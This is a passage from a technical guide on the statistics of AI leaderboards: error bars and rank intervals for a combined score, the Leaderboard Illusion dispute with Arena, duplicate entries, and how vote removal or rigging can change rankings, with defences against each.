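| ERNIE 5.0 | 0.361 | 0 | 0 |

Removing Grok from the pool drops Sol from first to fifth and puts Gemini in the lead. Sol's objective score is 0.063 below Gemini's. With Grok included, that gap is 14% of the range between the worst and best objective scores. Without Grok, the lowest score rises from 0.35 to 0.73, so the same gap becomes 83% of the range.

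A developer could exploit this by entering or withdrawing a very weak system. The original scores are much less vulnerable to this. Removing Grok would slightly change each system's average opponent, but based on the published ratings, Sol would still lead Gemini by about 0.727 to 0.713.

### Error bars for H

If the errors in A and P are independent, the standard error of H is approximately

SE(H) = √[(∂H/∂A × SE(A))² + (∂H/∂P × SE(P))²]

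Suppose A is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.01, and P is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.04. H is then 0.615. A small change in A moves H by 0.296 times as much, and a small change in P moves it by 0.757 times as much. Multiplying these factors by the standard errors of A and P gives 0.003 and 0.030, so the standard error of H is 0.030 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.67.

The human votes account for 99% of the variance. Halving the error in A would barely change the interval, while halving the error in P would reduce the standard error of H to 0.015. Organisers in this position should spend their money on more votes rather than more automatic tests.

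The formula is only a first check, because A and P usually come from the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit a system, both scores will be too high. Resampling both data sources together takes care of this:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw voters in the same way. If the draw includes a voter twice and a task three times, count that voter's vote on that task six times.
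3. Recalculate every system's A from the drawn tasks. Repeat the calibration, if there is one, and refit the Bradley–Terry model to get every P.
4. Calculate every H and the difference in H between each pair of systems.
5. Repeat the whole procedure about 2,000 times.

The spread of a system's H across the repeats is the standard error of H. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in A and P would raise this standard error from 0.030 to 0.032. The effect on comparisons between systems can be larger, because errors from shared tasks partly cancel.

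*AmbiHTMLBench* resampled pages 2,000 times, and Sol came first on the preference board every time. But it held the stand-in's predictions fixed, so its rank intervals leave out the stand-in's errors. None of the intervals covers more than two places, although the stand-in had put at least one system two or more places from its human rank. Some of that difference could be noise in the human ranking, but it suggests the intervals are too narrow.

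First place on H is even less certain. Sol leads by 0.013, and a rough conversion of the published ranges gives that lead a standard error of about 0.007. The lead is therefore about two standard errors at best, because the 0.007 leaves out errors in the objective scores and the stand-in.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval for H uses the counting rule described earlier for win rates, applied to the resampled differences in H. As in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the order of two entries counts as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

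With many pairs, some differences will look clear by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use Holm's correction to limit such errors. To find which of a system's nine rivals are better, organisers sort the nine p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.025/9, the next with 0.025/8 and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. They then do the same to find which rivals are worse.

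In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, rank intervals from the pairwise tests covered the true ranks 98% of the time even when some systems were tied. Skipping the tests and reporting the range of ranks that each system had in the resamples also gave 98% coverage when no systems were tied, but only 66% when some were. If two systems are equally good, both places are correct for each of them. But if one did better by luck in the original data, it will also rank higher in most resamples, so the ranges can miss one of the correct places.

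Organisers also have to decide whether the 95% applies to each interval or to the whole board. Marginal intervals are each correct 95% of the time, so on a board of 20 systems about one could be wrong. Simultaneous intervals are wider, because all of them must be correct at once 95% of the time. Marginal intervals are enough for a buyer who already had one system in mind, but simultaneous intervals are safer for most readers, who look first at whichever system is on top.

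The sampling unit can matter more than the statistical method. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranks 15 models on a test with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. With all 570,000 answers treated as independent, every model had a clear place. With the subjects treated as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The first analysis describes only that exact test, but buyers want to know how a system will do on new work. For the bakery leaderboard, the unit should therefore be the whole task, not each of its 30 checks.

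A clear difference may still be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, so that one system counts as better only if its lead clearly exceeds, say, 0.02. Organisers should set this margin before they see the scores.

### Updating the board

Repeated checking makes false findings more likely for rank intervals too, which matters because public leaderboards change all the time. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals 200 times as results arrived. The intervals were supposed to have a 5% error rate, but at least one was wrong in 30% to 51% of runs.

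Khosravi and Huo's remedy uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the first model at every new item. If the first model is no better than the second, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often anyone checks the results. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the first model is better. Khosravi and Huo combine the bets across all pairs to get rank intervals that stay valid after every item.

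Their method needs every system's score on the same items, so it works for A but can't give intervals for H, which comes from pairwise votes. A cruder solution for H is to fix the update dates in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With ten planned updates, each would use a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one.

### Minimum votes and what to print

LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, normally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes. Arena (2026) lowered the minimum to 1,000, though it usually collects more. For a system with A = 0.80 (standard error 0.01) and P = 0.50, the number of independent, decisive votes affects H roughly as follows:

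| Votes | Standard error of P | Standard error of H | 95% interval for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.556 to 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.591 to 0.640 |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.601 to 0.630 |

A maximum width for the interval is a better standard than a minimum number of votes, because ties and repeat voters make some votes less informative. The board should label a system's score preliminary until the system meets that standard. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a comparison of four ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when systems had similar numbers of comparisons. A new system with few votes could look stronger than it was.

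For the example with 156 votes, a row with A and P beside H might look like this:

| Rank interval | A | P | H | Votes | Failed outputs | Variants tested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 156 | 6 of 200 | 3 | Preliminary |

### Private tests and The Leaderboard Illusion

The number of variants tested belongs in the row because a developer who tries many versions and publishes only the best benefits from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this. It examined two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models are ranked on Chatbot Arena.

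To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

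Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It added that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit several variants. Willison objected that Arena's first response, on social media, had ignored the main point, that developers could choose their best result and hide the rest.

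Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical copies would on average score about 14 points too high. The simulation found a larger gain partly because its variants differed in quality, so testing them also helped find a better model. But even 11 points matter on a crowded leaderboard, where 45 points can separate first place from thirtieth. For a system with A = 0.80 and P = 0.50, an 11-point gain would raise H by about 0.012, nearly as much as Sol's lead over Gemini.

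Both sides are right about the identical copies. The copies had statistically compatible scores but appeared four models apart in the published order. Rank intervals would have shown readers that the order was uncertain.

Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, because a variant that won by chance has no advantage in the next round. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it now labels the model's score preliminary until the model has enough votes from after release. A stricter rule would exclude the earlier votes from the score. Arena still reports the results of unreleased variants only to their developers, so readers can't see how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each company to about three private variants at a time. Some developers would then test less before release, which is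 a real drawback, but organisers could publish the withheld scores under code names.

Their other complaints were about unequal access. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 of them as retired. It now keeps a public list of retired models.

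Developers can use data from the site to train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the Arena Hard prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge decides those wins, so the gain with human voters is unknown. Organisers can avoid this dispute by giving every entrant the same data or none.

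### Duplicate entries

A developer can also benefit from luck by publicly entering nearly identical systems under different names. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can help the developer even when every voter is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score.

Under one proposal, each developer ranks its own entries before the votes come in. If the votes contradict that order, all the entries involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks copy 1 of a model above copy 2, and the votes give them 1,490 and 1,510 points. Both then get 1,490, the score copy 1 would have had without the lucky copy. The method also improves the ranking when developers know which of their models is better. Organisers with a small pool can instead accept one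 entry per model and ask for a description of what changed in each new version.

Duplicates also distort H systematically, because they change the average opponent. Suppose someone entered six more copies of ERNIE, the weakest system on the *AmbiHTMLBench* preference board. Based on the published ratings, Sol's P would rise from 0.716 to 0.782 and Gemini's from 0.645 to 0.724. Gemini would gain more and move ahead of Sol on H, by 0.764 to 0.763.

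*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes comparing two systems by counting the tasks on which one does at least as well as the other. Other entrants can't affect this comparison, but the counts don't give each system a single score to use in the harmonic mean. For H, organisers can instead expand the fixed reference opponent described earlier into a fixed list that new systems don't join.

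### When a few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. In both, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts a system's strength by the difference between the actual and the expected result.

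Other leaderboards were more robust. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes on WebDev Arena and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, which uses expert voters and carefully written questions. The test picks out the most damaging votes, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. It is mainly useful for showing that the top two models were practically tied. It also gives organisers a short list of influential votes to inspect before publication, though they shouldn't delete a vote just because it is surprising.

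Dishonest voters can exploit the same weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding a few hundred votes could move a model up a board with about 1.7 million votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found that boards without defences were vulnerable. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on protections that made manipulation much more expensive. In 2025, LMArena listed its safeguards, including bot detection, daily vote limits and a delay before publication so staff could investigate problems.

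Rounds with recruited voters are less exposed because organisers know who took part, but they are also small. In a round with 20 systems and 1,900 votes, each system appears in about 190. For a system with A = 0.80 and P = 0.50, turning ten losses into wins would raise P by about 0.05 and H by about 0.04.

Organisers can publish how many forged votes each lead could withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates this for 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Leads between well-separated models could withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes, while the closest leads were not guaranteed to withstand any. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo could withstand 345 forged votes when the calculation covered only that pair, and 225 when it covered every pair on the board at once.
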